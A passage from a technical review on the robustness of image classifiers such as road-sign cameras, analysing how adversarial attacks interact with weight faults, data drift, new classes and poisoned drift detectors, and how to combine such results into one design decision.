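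The adversarially trained network was less resistant to weight changes than the ordinary network. A network trained to resist weight changes, using the penalties at small limits of 0.01, was only slightly better than the ordinary one against image changes. The best network combined adversarial training with the ζ penalty, and its area was about 24% larger than with adversarial training alone. It also beat a network trained with both penalties but without adversarial training.

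These comparisons have several weaknesses. The adversarially trained networks used a different training algorithm from the others, which could itself affect how sensitive the weights are. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. It also doesn't specify whether the attack had to use one set of weight changes for all the test images or could choose new ones for each image. If it could choose new ones, the attacker was stronger than any real attacker, because a real one can't rewrite a camera's memory between one road sign and the next.

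### Measured interactions

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, report enough numbers to calculate the interaction, which is the difference between the loss under both threats together and the sum of the losses under each alone. They used a small MNIST network with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and one dense layer. They trained it for ten rounds in the ordinary way, then for five more on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The attack was 40-step projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.3.

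To create faults, they forced randomly chosen weights to zero and left them there. Such "stuck-at-zero" faults occur in some chips that store each weight in a physical device. They also pruned some of the networks by deleting the smallest weights and retraining the rest. The table gives averages over five runs, with 40% of the remaining weights forced to zero. The last column is calculated from the other accuracies.

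| Weights pruned | No threat | Attack alone | Faults alone | Both (standard deviation) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% | 91.17% | 70.41% | 60.47% (29.5) | −2.8 points |
| 20% | 98.35% | 92.25% | 80.89% | 71.07% (10.6) | −3.7 points |
| 40% | 98.32% | 91.26% | 93.60% | 81.07% (4.7) | −5.5 points |
| 60% | 98.39% | 92.32% | 89.10% | 78.95% (7.4) | −4.1 points |
| 80% | 98.33% | 89.59% | 72.36% | 54.82% (17.8) | −8.8 points |

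All five interactions are negative, so the attack and the faults together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. In the unpruned network, the attack lowered accuracy by 7.2 points without faults and 9.9 points with them. The difference is larger when the loss is measured as a share of the images the network would otherwise have labelled correctly, at 7% without faults and 14% with them.

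Predicting the combined accuracy by multiplying the two accuracies and dividing by the clean accuracy also gives negative interactions, from −4.7 to −11.1 points. Dangarikar and Merkel also tried the one-step FGSM attack, for which the adding rule gives interactions of −5.6 to −8.4 points.

The sizes are much less certain. In the unpruned network, accuracy under faults alone had a standard deviation of 31 points, so some patterns of zeroed weights ruined the network while others did little harm. An average over five such runs can easily be off by more than 10 points. Even at 40% pruning, where the runs varied least, the interaction is only about 2.4 times its standard error if the four accuracies are treated as independent. With five runs, it would need to be about 2.8 times to be significant at the 5% level.

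This calculation may be too pessimistic. If the clean and attacked images went through the same damaged networks, a bad fault pattern lowered both accuracies, and much of the variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Publishing the interaction for each run would show how much it varies. The interaction has the same sign at all five pruning levels, which is suggestive, but five independent random signs would all match one time in 16, and the five levels may not be independent.

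The same formula gives an interaction of +6.7 points for the unpruned network at a fault rate of 80%, but only because the faults alone cut accuracy to 11.8%, close to the accuracy of random guessing.

Dangarikar and Merkel don't state whether they recomputed the attacks after adding the faults, and one result raises doubts about how strong the attacks were. On the damaged, unpruned network, accuracy was 59.18% under FGSM and 60.47% under 40-step projected gradient descent. The 40-step attack should cause more errors than single-step FGSM, as it did on the undamaged network, where accuracy was 2.9 points lower under the 40-step attack. They may have computed the attacks on the undamaged network and reused them, or the faults may have made the gradients unreliable. Either way, a better attack on the damaged network could push accuracy under attack and faults together below 60% and make the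 interaction more negative.

They conclude that pruning had little effect on fault tolerance, but the data vary too much to rule out a big effect in either direction. At 40% faults, average accuracy on clean images ranged from 70% to 94% across pruning levels.

The experiment also doesn't test how an attack interacts with the few huge weights that bit flips can create in floating-point memory. Its faults force weights to zero, which can't change a weight by more than its own size.

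### Does adversarial training make networks more fragile?

If adversarial training made a camera's image classifier less tolerant of weight faults, the manufacturer would have to balance one protection against the other. Tsai and colleagues found this effect in a dense network, and Dangarikar and Merkel found it in a convolutional one. On clean images, the adversarially trained version of the convolutional network started to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinarily trained version, and the gap became noticeable above 20% faults. But the adversarially trained version was also trained for 15 rounds instead of ten, so the longer training could explain part of the gap.

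*Mind the Scaling Factors*, by Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues, also reports that adversarially trained convolutional networks with integer weights were more likely to fail because of hardware errors. The paper links this to the scale by which the network multiplies each integer. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, an 8-bit format can use a scale of 0.01, and flipping a weight's top bit changes that weight by 1.28. If a single weight grows to 5.08, the scale for the whole layer rises to 0.04, and the same flip changes any weight in the layer by 5.12.

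If a few large weights cause the fragility, keeping weights within a narrow range might remove much of it. The fragility would then come from how the network stores its weights rather than being an unavoidable result of resisting attacks.

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues made the claim earlier, in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019), but on weaker evidence. They mostly measured the gap between training and test accuracy rather than injecting faults, because older research had found that networks with a small gap also tend to tolerate faults. For adversarial training they used TRADES, which penalises the network when its output for an attacked image differs from its output for the original. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Tikhonov regularisation is a penalty with roughly the same effect as adding a little random noise to the training images.

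| Training method | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.50% | 86.24% | 9.26 points |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 89.19% | 82.24% | 6.95 points |
| TRADES, L∞ limit 2/255 | 90.12% | 81.93% | 8.19 points |
| TRADES, L∞ limit 4/255 | 91.02% | 80.05% | 10.97 points |
| TRADES, L∞ limit 8/255 | 93.26% | 76.04% | 17.22 points |

By this measure, mild adversarial training made the network slightly more fault-tolerant than ordinary training did, and only stronger adversarial training made it less fault-tolerant. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps for ordinary and adversarial training differed by less than one point. The measure is also doubtful because a network that guesses at random has no gap and would count as perfectly fault-tolerant.

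Duddu and colleagues ran one direct test, in which they forced weights to zero. When they raised the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by 26.93% and the regularised network's by 1.14%. They didn't include the ordinary network, so the test may show only that Tikhonov regularisation makes a network unusually tolerant of zeroed weights. The test also didn't involve an attack, so it can't measure how attacks and weight faults interact.

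### The decision-boundary explanation

Dangarikar and Merkel suggest an explanation based on decision boundaries. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the decision boundary is the surface where the classifier switches labels. Adversarial training pushes this surface away from the training images so that a small change can't carry an image across it. Faults in the weights then move parts of the surface back towards the images, so smaller attacks succeed again. They stress that their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

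The explanation accounts for the negative interactions better than for the fragility. If faults bring the boundary closer to the images, an attack of fixed size will fool the network more often, which is consistent with the table of interactions. However, an adversarially trained network starts with its boundary further from the images than an ordinary network does. If faults moved both boundaries by the same distance, the adversarially trained network should have kept more of its accuracy on clean images, but it kept less.

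So the faults must move its boundary further, and the explanation doesn't provide a reason. Adversarial training may leave the correct label with a smaller lead over the others, so that the same error in the scores is more likely to change the prediction. That would fit the result of Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, whose clipped network tolerated bit flips less well when they trained it to be less confident. Measuring the leads in both kinds of network, and how far a given fault shifts the scores in each, would test this.

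### Evidence from larger networks

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found a more encouraging pattern in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which are much larger than the MNIST networks above. They measured how much the loss under attack rises when the weights change:

average over random weight changes v of [highest loss under attack with weights w + v] − [highest loss under attack with weights w].

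A network with a low value is called "flat" because its loss hardly changes as its weights change. The random changes to each layer's weights could have an L2 norm up to half that of the weights themselves. The researchers recomputed the attack for every altered set of weights, since reusing an old attack would underestimate the loss.

The adversarially trained networks that best resisted attacks also tended to be the flattest, across many training methods. Several techniques that make a network flatter also made it more robust to attacks, including weight clipping, which Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues had used to protect networks against bit flips. A manufacturer who clips the weights of a camera's network might therefore gain some protection against both attacks and bit flips.

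This doesn't refute the fragility claim. The comparison included only adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether they are more or less fragile than ordinary ones. It also concerns the loss on attacked images, and the paper warns that flatness on clean images can't be expected to go with robustness. Flatness is also not the same as the interaction between attacks and weight faults, because calculating the interaction also requires the effect of the weight changes on clean images. Chosen weight changes still raised the loss quickly, even when they were limited to 0.5% of each layer's size.

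Overfitting may explain part of the disagreement. During long adversarial training, a network's loss on attacked training images keeps falling, while its loss on attacked test images eventually rises. Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that the network became much less flat during this phase and that stopping earlier gave a flatter one. The 17-point gap that Duddu and colleagues measured could come from the same overfitting. If so, some of the fragility would be fairly easy to avoid by stopping training earlier.

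The designs behind four of these results differ so much that they hardly test the same claim.

| Study | Change to the weights | Comparison with an ordinary network | Attack computed on the changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Small chosen changes to all weights | Yes | Yes, at every step |
| Dangarikar and Merkel | Random weights forced to zero | On clean images | Not stated |
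| Duddu and colleagues | Random weights forced to zero | Only through the training–test gap | No attack in the fault test |
| Stutz, Hein and Schiele | Random or chosen changes to all weights | No | Yes |

None of the four studies flipped stored bits, the fault that a sign camera is most likely to suffer. The results from Fasfous and colleagues are closer to that case. Together, the studies make it plausible that adversarial training often reduces fault tolerance, but the size of the effect probably depends on the number format, the spread of the weights and when training stops. A manufacturer should repeat its bit-flip test after adversarial training instead of assuming that the earlier result still applies.

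### Telling an attack from a fault

Treating attacks and weight faults as versions of one problem can be useful for testing. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) describes an attacked image as an external fault, alongside internal faults such as dead neurons. But an operator repairing the system needs to know which of the two occurred.

Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, for a network divided between two computers. The first layers run on a small device, for example in a car, and send their output by radio to a server that runs the rest. If the device's hardware is defective, the car can send its raw images to the server, which runs the whole network, but this adds some delay. If an attacker is tampering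 with the radio link, the operator can encrypt it and meanwhile run a smaller, less accurate network entirely in the car.

A wrong diagnosis could make things worse. Sending raw images over a link that an attacker controls gives the attacker more to tamper with, while moving all the computation to a defective device exposes more of it to the defect.

Esposito and colleagues trained a small network to label corrupted outputs of the first part of a ResNet-50 as "attack" or "fault". They simulated faults by flipping between 0.4% and 10% of the bits at chosen positions in these outputs, without changing the stored weights. They created attacks by altering the image step by step to increase the overall size of the output until the server's label changed. Accuracy was 90% when the device sent 2 channels of data, 76% with 3, 94% with 6, 77% with 9 and 87% with 12. There is no clear trend with the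 number of channels, so chance in training may have played a large part.

All the examples came from 50 images. It is unclear from the paper whether the test images differed from the training images. If they didn't, accuracy on new scenes may be lower than reported. In most versions, the classifier mistook faults for attacks more often than attacks for faults, and the paper suggests this may be due to the small number of images.

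The classifier's 94% accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of attacks and faults. If attacks are much rarer than faults in real use, most of its attack warnings could be wrong. For example, if only 10 of 1,000 corrupted outputs came from attacks and the classifier were right 94% of the time on each kind, it would label about 9 attacks and 59 faults as attacks, so roughly six out of seven attack warnings would be wrong. An attacker who knew about the classifier could also try to make an attack look like a fault.

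The classifier has only two possible outputs, and neither means that both threats are present. If a sign camera has a sticker in view and flipped bits in memory, both diagnoses are needed. Reloading clean weights repairs the memory but leaves the sticker on the sign, and retraining the damaged network on pictures of the sticker could make it depend on the faulty weights. If someone flipped the bits with Rowhammer, reloading helps only until the next attack, so the operator also has to stop the attacker's program from running on the same chip.

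When the fault is in stored weights, a simpler check can separate the two causes. The camera can compare a checksum of its weights with the original value, or run a fixed set of stored images through the network, as the classifier by Moskalenko's group did. A sticker on the road can't change either result. If the check fails, the camera should reload its weights before anyone investigates the sign, because an image that fooled the damaged network may not fool the repaired one.

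## Attacks on classifiers whose data and classes change

A sign classifier that stays in use for years will encounter weather, redrawn signs and new classes that were missing from its training images, and an attacker can strike during any of these changes. Ordinary attack tests don't cover this, because they usually use images similar to the training images and a network that has stopped learning.

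### Attacking images from a shifted distribution

Shifted data can contain objects that the network never learned or, as *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes, familiar objects in a new setting, such as a sketch instead of a photograph. For familiar objects, the test has four steps:

1. Measure an adversarially trained network's accuracy on its ordinary test images, with and without an attack.
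2. Replace the images with a shifted set that has the same classes, such as photographs from another source or the original images with added fog.
3. Search for a new attack on each shifted image, within the perturbation budget used in training.
4. Measure the accuracy again, with and without the attack.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 706 networks, mostly for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each dataset had 79 sets of test images, made up of four shifted collections and 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used an attack that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

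On average, the shifts lowered accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ changes, 20 points for those trained against L2 changes, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. Some shifts caused much larger drops, such as 30 points for fog and 32 for a change of contrast on CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks.

We can also use these results to calculate the interaction between attack and shift. The table shows averages over all the shifts for four CIFAR-10 networks, named after their training methods. BDM trains on extra generated images, and FBF trains with a fast single-step attack.

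| Method | Original images | Original, attacked | Shifted images | Shifted, attacked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% | 44.4% | −9.1 points |
| HAT | 88.1% | 60.9% | 69.4% | 35.1% | −7.1 points |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.6% | 66.5% | 31.6% | −2.6 points |
| FBF | 83.3% | 43.3% | 64.9% | 25.3% | +0.4 points |

For BDM, the attack made 24% of the correct answers wrong on original images and 42% on shifted ones. FBF's interaction is close to zero if the tester adds losses, but the attack still made 61% of its correct answers wrong after the shift, compared with 48% before. If the tester multiplies accuracies instead, all four interactions are negative, from −8.4 to −13.3 points.

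A classifier that tolerates a shift may still fail when the shifted images are also attacked. CARD-Deck, a leading method against image corruptions, had 83.5% accuracy on the shifted images without an attack, higher than any network in the table, but only 0.5% under attack.

### Predicting the shifted score from the original one

Networks that did better under attack on the original images usually did better on the shifted ones too. For most shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation between networks. Li and colleagues note that RobustBench had found a similar pattern earlier, but from only 39 models and three shifts.

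The line fitted poorly for noise, fog, contrast and a collection of drawings and other artistic versions of the CIFAR-10 classes. For these shifts, it fitted even worse when Li and colleagues left out the weaker networks. The prediction is therefore least reliable for the strongest networks, which are the ones a manufacturer chooses among. For example, HAT slightly outperformed another method, AWP, on attacked original images (60.9% against 60.1%) but was three points worse on attacked shifted ones. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy under attack fell by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

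Fitting the line normally requires labelled images from the new distribution. However, Li and colleagues found that the share of attacked images to which two networks give the same label also followed a straight line in the two shifts they checked. It may therefore be possible to predict the drop from unlabelled images. A camera manufacturer could try this with a week of unlabelled snowy pictures.

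Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a hypothetical network with 100% accuracy on attacked original images. They predicted that it would score only 66% on attacked shifted images for CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks, 71% with L2 attacks and 43% for ImageNet. A line drawn through just BDM and FBF gives almost the same answer for the first case, about 65%. But the best real network scored 70.7% on attacked original images, so the prediction depends on nearly 30 points of extrapolation, and networks trained with a new method might not follow the line.

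They also warn that more robust networks lose more under shift. This is true in percentage points, but BDM kept 63% of its accuracy under attack when the data shifted, while FBF kept only 58%. Raising accuracy under attack on the original data still raises it on shifted data, but by less. On ImageNet images with fog, a ten-point gain on the original data brought a gain of only about one point.

The comparison predates MeanSparse, the current RobustBench record holder, so it can't show whether the newest networks follow the same trends. It also covers only virtual drift.

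### How learning a new class can undo adversarial training

When R-118 arrives, the trainer has to change the weights. Forgetting can then separately affect the old classes and the network's resistance to attacks on them.

The simple classifier from earlier shows how an update can make an image easier to attack without changing its clean score. The classifier has 3,072 weights of 0.01, so an L∞ attack of 8/255 can shift its score by 0.96. Suppose that training on a new class raises half of the weights to 0.03 and lowers the other half to −0.01. The sum of the weights stays the same, so an evenly grey image gets the same score as before. But the attacker can now darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative ones, which shifts the score by 1.93. A grey image with a score of 1.2 was therefore safe from this attack before the update but isn't afterwards.

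The tester therefore has to repeat the attack after every update, starting the search afresh against the current network. The attack may aim at any label, including the new ones. The forgetting formula for clean images also applies to attacked images if r(t, j) is the accuracy under attack on class group j after training on group t. The tester again needs a comparison network trained on all the classes at once, but this time with adversarial training.

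Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, combined existing incremental methods with adversarial training and found that acquiring new knowledge conflicted with keeping the old. In a robust network, the loss normally changes little when the image changes slightly. They found that this flatness disappeared as the network learned new classes, so a small attack could have a larger effect, as in the example above. Their method, FLAIR, is designed to preserve this flatness, and they report that it clearly outperformed the combinations.

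Gradient masking can also make the loss look flat, so a method that aims for flatness should be tested with gradient-free attacks too. An incremental method that outperforms others may still produce a network that performs far worse than one that learned all the classes together.

Missing old data makes the problem harder. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (2023) points to the resulting imbalance between classes. With a rehearsal memory of 500 images, a CIFAR-10 network that is learning its last two classes has about 62 stored images for each old class and 5,000 images for each new one, a ratio of 80 to 1. The trainer can show the stored images more often, but the network may then learn to resist attacks on those images and few others. *Robustness-preserving Lifelong Learning via Dataset Condensation* (2023) treats staying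 robust while adding classes as a separate problem and uses condensation, which compresses a dataset into a much smaller one.

### New attacks on old classes

New attack methods can appear even when the classes stay the same. Dai and Xiang (2024) argue in *Position* that a defence should include a quick way to adapt to them. In one version of the problem, which they call "continual adaptive robustness", the defender learns over time what kinds of change attackers can make and updates the network each time.

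*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives the example of a company that trains its network against small pixel changes and then deploys it. Researchers later publish an attack that shifts parts of the image, and the network can't resist it. The company wants to fix this before attackers exploit it, without making the network vulnerable to small pixel changes again.

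In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy under L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 did not predict accuracy under a spatial attack called StAdv. A network trained only against StAdv had 0.1% accuracy under the L∞ attack. It had never trained on L∞ changes, so its low accuracy was not caused by forgetting, but the result suggests that updating a camera against only the newest attack could leave it vulnerable to others.

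The 2025 paper proposes continuing to train the network as attacks appear, with an added penalty on its raw scores. According to Talluri, who reviews the work, it covers more than 100 combinations of attacks, and the method helps the network stay resistant to earlier ones. He adds that the method offers no guarantee against kinds of attack outside the training set.

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes a defence that adapts to each new attack from only a few examples, and reports that the defence's performance levels off as attacks accumulate. The paper suggests from this that a defence could become lasting once it has adapted to a diverse enough set of attacks. Performance might also have levelled off because the later attacks in the test resembled the earlier ones. Holding back a whole family of attacks, such as all the spatial ones, until the end would help distinguish the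 two explanations.

A complete test would introduce both new attacks and new classes, and measure accuracy under each attack for each group of classes. Five class groups and four attacks would give 20 accuracies. Averaging them could hide the most likely gap, in which the network resists the newest attack on the newest classes but not on the oldest classes.

### Misleading a drift detector

The attacks described so far alter the images that a classifier has to label. An attacker can also tamper with the labelled examples the classifier learns from, which is called poisoning, and create false signs of drift or hide real drift.

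An attacker can easily trigger a false alarm. The earlier detector raises an alarm if a 95% accurate classifier makes 12 or more errors in 100 labelled images. If an attacker gives ten of the 100 false labels, nearly all ten count as errors. The other 90 contribute 4.5 errors on average, so the detector raises an alarm about 94% of the time. The operator may then retrain the classifier on recent data, including the false labels.

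Hiding drift from this detector is harder. After a swap of two labels, the error rate rises to 24%. To bring it below 12%, the attacker would have to supply about 63% of the labelled images, all with their old labels.

A detector that compares recent errors with earlier ones has a different weakness. The attacker can slowly raise the share of false labels to 20%, which brings the measured error rate to 24%, and stop adding them when the swap happens. Real errors then replace the false ones, so the measured rate stays at 24% and the detector misses the swap.

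Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe both aims and add a third, which is to use up the labelling budget. Where labels are expensive, false examples that look new can do this even if the expert recognises every one. They also distinguish scattered false examples from coherent groups. A scattered false label may look like an ordinary mistake, but a coherent group resembles a genuine new pattern, so a filter for odd examples is likely to let it through.

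### Detectors under poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk compared five existing drift detectors with their own, RRBM-DD, on 12 streams of one to ten million examples. The streams contained measurements such as sensor readings and network traffic, not images. The classifier was a decision tree that kept learning. In one test, they gave random false labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples. In the other, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 examples.

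RRBM-DD is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the incoming examples and monitors the trend of its errors for changes. To protect against poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme examples on its training and can ignore inputs that fit a model of noise. Without these protections, it performed only slightly better than the existing detectors.

Korycki and Krawczyk define their measure as a relative loss of performance, so lower should be better, but they treat higher values as better. Their formula for the average also divides by the number of poisoning levels twice. With five levels, the result could never exceed 0.2, yet they report values up to 0.95. The reported values make sense only as the share of performance that the system kept. The table presents them as that share, averaged over the 12 streams, and includes WSTD, the best of the five existing detectors.

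| Poisoning | Examples with labels | WSTD | RRBM-DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random false labels | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Random false labels | 5–30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Coherent false groups | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Coherent false groups | 5–30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Coherent groups did more damage even though they made up much less of the stream. One hundred groups contain 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of a stream of one million. Korycki and Krawczyk report that with enough groups, the classifier did worse than random guessing whichever existing detector it used. On their largest stream, about 96,000 genuine examples separated one group from the next on average, so each group's effect would have to last a very long time to produce this result. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

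The attackers in these tests were also weak. Korycki and Krawczyk stress that poisoning differs from noise because someone designs it to do harm, but their first test flips random labels, which is noise by their own definition. Neither test includes an attacker who knows how RRBM-DD works and searches for false examples that it reconstructs well. As with defences against altered images, only such an adaptive attack could show how much of RRBM-DD's advantage is real.

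No detector can tell false examples from a genuine change using the stream alone if the two look exactly alike. The operator of a sign camera can also check published regulations, which is where new sign codes come from. The operator could hold an alarm about changed labels until someone finds the matching regulation. No such record exists for snow or worn paint, so the operator would have to check where those images came from.

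### Weight faults while the classifier keeps learning

A fixed network can always reload a clean copy of its weights, but one that learns in use keeps replacing that copy. If a bit in a weight flips before an update, training adds a small correction to the wrong value and writes the result back. A checksum computed after the update will match this wrong value, so it won't reveal the error.

In *RobustNCL*, Putra, Zhou and Shafique (2026) studied faults in networks that learn one task after another. They used spiking networks, which pass brief pulses between their units to save energy, with 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped random bits after the first training and again after every new task. They tested two learning methods, one that gave each task its own part of the network and one that replayed 2,000 stored examples. To protect the networks, they recorded the range of the clean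 weights and moved any weight that later fell outside it to the nearest limit. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes.

| Bit error rate | Separate parts, unprotected | Separate parts, protected | Replay, unprotected | Replay, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 70.39% | 85.42% | 88.80% | 88.03% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50.00% | 84.78% | 88.49% | 88.58% |
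| 1 in 100,000 | 50.00% | 85.25% | 87.85% | 88.32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | – | – | 50.00% | 88.98% |
| 1 in 2,000 | – | – | 50.00% | 86.37% |

The network is given the pair of classes each image belongs to, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. A camera that reads signs would not have this information, so its task would be harder.

The protection works against random flips and added at most 2.3% to the running time. But it can't detect a wrong value inside the normal range, such as a weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and an attacker who chooses which bits to flip could aim for such changes. Putra and colleagues also tested two other replacement values, zero and the most common weight. Their claim of staying within 0.5% of fault-free accuracy applies to the best of the three values in each case. At the highest rate in the table, the other two were about two points worse.

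They don't report how much results vary between runs, but some variation is visible. On Fashion-MNIST, the unprotected replay network scored 87.37% at a fault rate of 1 in 100,000 and 94.14% at a rate five times higher. More faults shouldn't help, so the difference is probably due to which bits happened to flip.

### Does further training repair a fault?

The replay network tolerated roughly 100 times more faults than the network with separate parts. Replay trains on old and new tasks together, which might repair earlier damage, while faults in separate parts could accumulate. But five rounds of faults can leave at most about five times as many flipped bits as one round, so accumulation alone can't explain the gap. Another reason, according to Putra and colleagues, is that faults also hit the parts that had not yet learned a task, which gave them a bad starting point and made them hard to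 train. In that case, a fault harms what the network learns later as well as what it already knows.

Rounding limits which weight faults further training can repair. An 8-bit weight that jumps from 0.50 to −0.78 could return through many small updates. A 32-bit weight that jumps to 1.7 × 10^38 can't, because subtracting an ordinary update from such a large number leaves it unchanged after rounding. The rest of the network would have to learn to compensate for it, if it can still learn.

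The experiments by Putra and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. Nor does the 2022 experiment by Moskalenko's group, which drew new faults before every training batch. A direct test would keep the faults fixed:

1. Train a network on nine CIFAR-10 classes and make two copies.
2. Flip a fixed set of bits in one copy.
3. Teach both copies the tenth class with the same batches in the same order.
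4. Measure accuracy on the old classes and the new one separately, with and without an attack.
5. Replace each weight that had a flipped bit with the value of the same weight in the undamaged copy, and measure again.

If training has repaired the faulty weights, the replacement will change very little. If accuracy rises, the fault was still reducing it. If accuracy falls, the rest of the network has adapted to the wrong values, and correcting them later would make the classifier worse. The weights of two copies can also diverge during training for reasons unrelated to the fault, so the tester should replace the same number of randomly chosen healthy weights as a control.

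The test needs many fault patterns and at least two number formats, since an 8-bit network may recover where a 32-bit one can't. Permanent faults need a separate run in which the same memory bits return to their wrong values after every update.

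## Turning many results into one judgement

A manufacturer that tests a sign camera against attacks, bit flips, new classes and drift gets several accuracy figures but needs to make a single decision, such as which of two designs to sell. Any rule that combines the figures into one answer gives each threat a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately.

### Why the strengths have no common scale

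A pixel budget of 8/255, a bit error rate of 0.1%, one new class and a swap of two labels have no common unit, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which test is harshest. Comparing the threats by how much they reduce accuracy doesn't help, because the reduction depends on the classifier. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, a 1% bit error rate lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 28 points and a hardened network's by less than two.

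*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measures the difficulty of an image attack by the error rate of a network trained specifically to resist it. This measure doesn't work for real drift. A network trained on swapped labels would be as accurate as the original network was on the old labels, so the swap would count as no harder than clean images. Yet the accuracy of a classifier that hasn't learned the swap drops from 95% to 76%.

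To compare the threats, the manufacturer needs a model of use, which is an estimate of how often each threat occurs, how strong it is and how much harm a wrong label causes.

### An average and a minimum can disagree

Suppose two cameras, A and B, are both 95% accurate when no threat is present. The table gives their accuracy under each threat, with the same fixed amount of retraining after the new class and the drift.

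| Threat | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 20% | 60% |
| Bit flips | 94% | 66% |
| New class | 92% | 64% |
| Concept drift | 90% | 62% |
| Average | 74% | 63% |
| Minimum | 20% | 60% |

Camera A has the better average score across the four threats, but camera B has the better minimum. Using the average treats the threats as equally common and equally harmful, while using the minimum counts only the threat each camera handles worst.

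Both rules also depend on how strong the tester makes each test. With half the pixel budget, A's accuracy under attack might rise to 65% and B's to 75%. B's lowest accuracy would then be 62%, under drift, and A would win by both rules.

### Weighting by likelihood and cost

The usual alternative is to add up the expected cost of errors:

expected cost = sum over threats k of n_k × c_k × (1 − a_k),

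where n_k is the number of images per million that threat k affects, c_k is the cost of a wrong label and a_k is the accuracy under that threat. In the next table, a wrong label under attack costs 100 times as much as any other, because an attacker would pick the stop sign at a busy junction.

| Threat | Images per million | Cost of a wrong label | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 10 | 100 | 800 | 400 |
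| Bit flips | 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 340 |
| New class | 5,000 | 1 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Concept drift | 20,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 7,600 |
| Total | | | 3,260 | 10,140 |

Camera A is much cheaper on these figures. The sum assumes that threats never coincide, so it leaves out any interaction between them.

The manufacturer can estimate the number of memory faults from returned cameras and the number of new signs from published regulations. The number of attacks is harder to estimate because attackers respond to which cameras are on the road. If the manufacturer sells camera A and somebody publishes a sticker that fools it 80% of the time, ten attacked images per million could become thousands. If it sells camera B, fewer people may try to attack it. The number of attacks therefore depends on which camera the manufacturer sells, which is the decision the estimate is supposed to inform. A year without attacks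 on an older camera is also weak evidence about a new one.

Dai and colleagues suggest using the expected error if the defender knows how often the attacker uses each attack, and mention the worst error as another option. Computing the worst error doesn't require these frequencies, but someone still has to decide which attacks and strengths to include.

It may be easier to calculate how frequent attacks would have to be to change the decision. Camera A saves 7,280 on the three threats that don't involve an attacker, but each attacked image costs it 40 more than camera B. Camera B therefore becomes the better choice above 182 attacked images per million. The manufacturer can judge whether attacks are likely to exceed that level without predicting their exact number.

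### Nine kinds of attack in MultiRobustBench

Even for image attacks alone, averages and minimums can lead to different choices. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 tests. Three types are L1, L2 and L∞ changes. The other six shift colours, move pixels slightly (StAdv), stretch the image elastically, alter its JPEG-compressed form (two types, with different limits), or stay within a limit on LPIPS, a distance meant to match how different two images look to people.

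An accuracy of 40% may be good against a strong attack and poor against a weak one. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each network with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against exactly the attack in question. If acc(h, P) is the accuracy of network h under attack P, and acc*(P) is the specialist's, the two versions of their competitiveness ratio (CR) are

average CR = 100 × average over all P of [acc(h, P) ÷ acc*(P)]

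worst CR = 100 × smallest value of [acc(h, P) ÷ acc*(P)].

For example, if a network scores 45% under an L∞ attack where the specialist scores 50%, and 2% under StAdv where the specialist scores 60%, its two ratios are 90 and 3.3. Its average CR is about 47 and its worst CR is 3.3.

Among the 16 networks, the highest average CR was 67.76, but the highest worst CR was 3.30. By worst CR, every network did worse than a program that always answers "cat". That program would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10's test images under any attack, and its worst CR would be at least 10 because no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy. The worst CR uses one attack for the whole test set, so an attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as much damage.

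The "cat" program would also rank first by worst CR, which is a good reason to combine any minimum with a required clean accuracy. The three best real networks by worst CR had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 and ranked only fourth to sixth by average CR. The top network by worst CR had 72.47% clean accuracy, compared with 88.87% for the top network by average CR.

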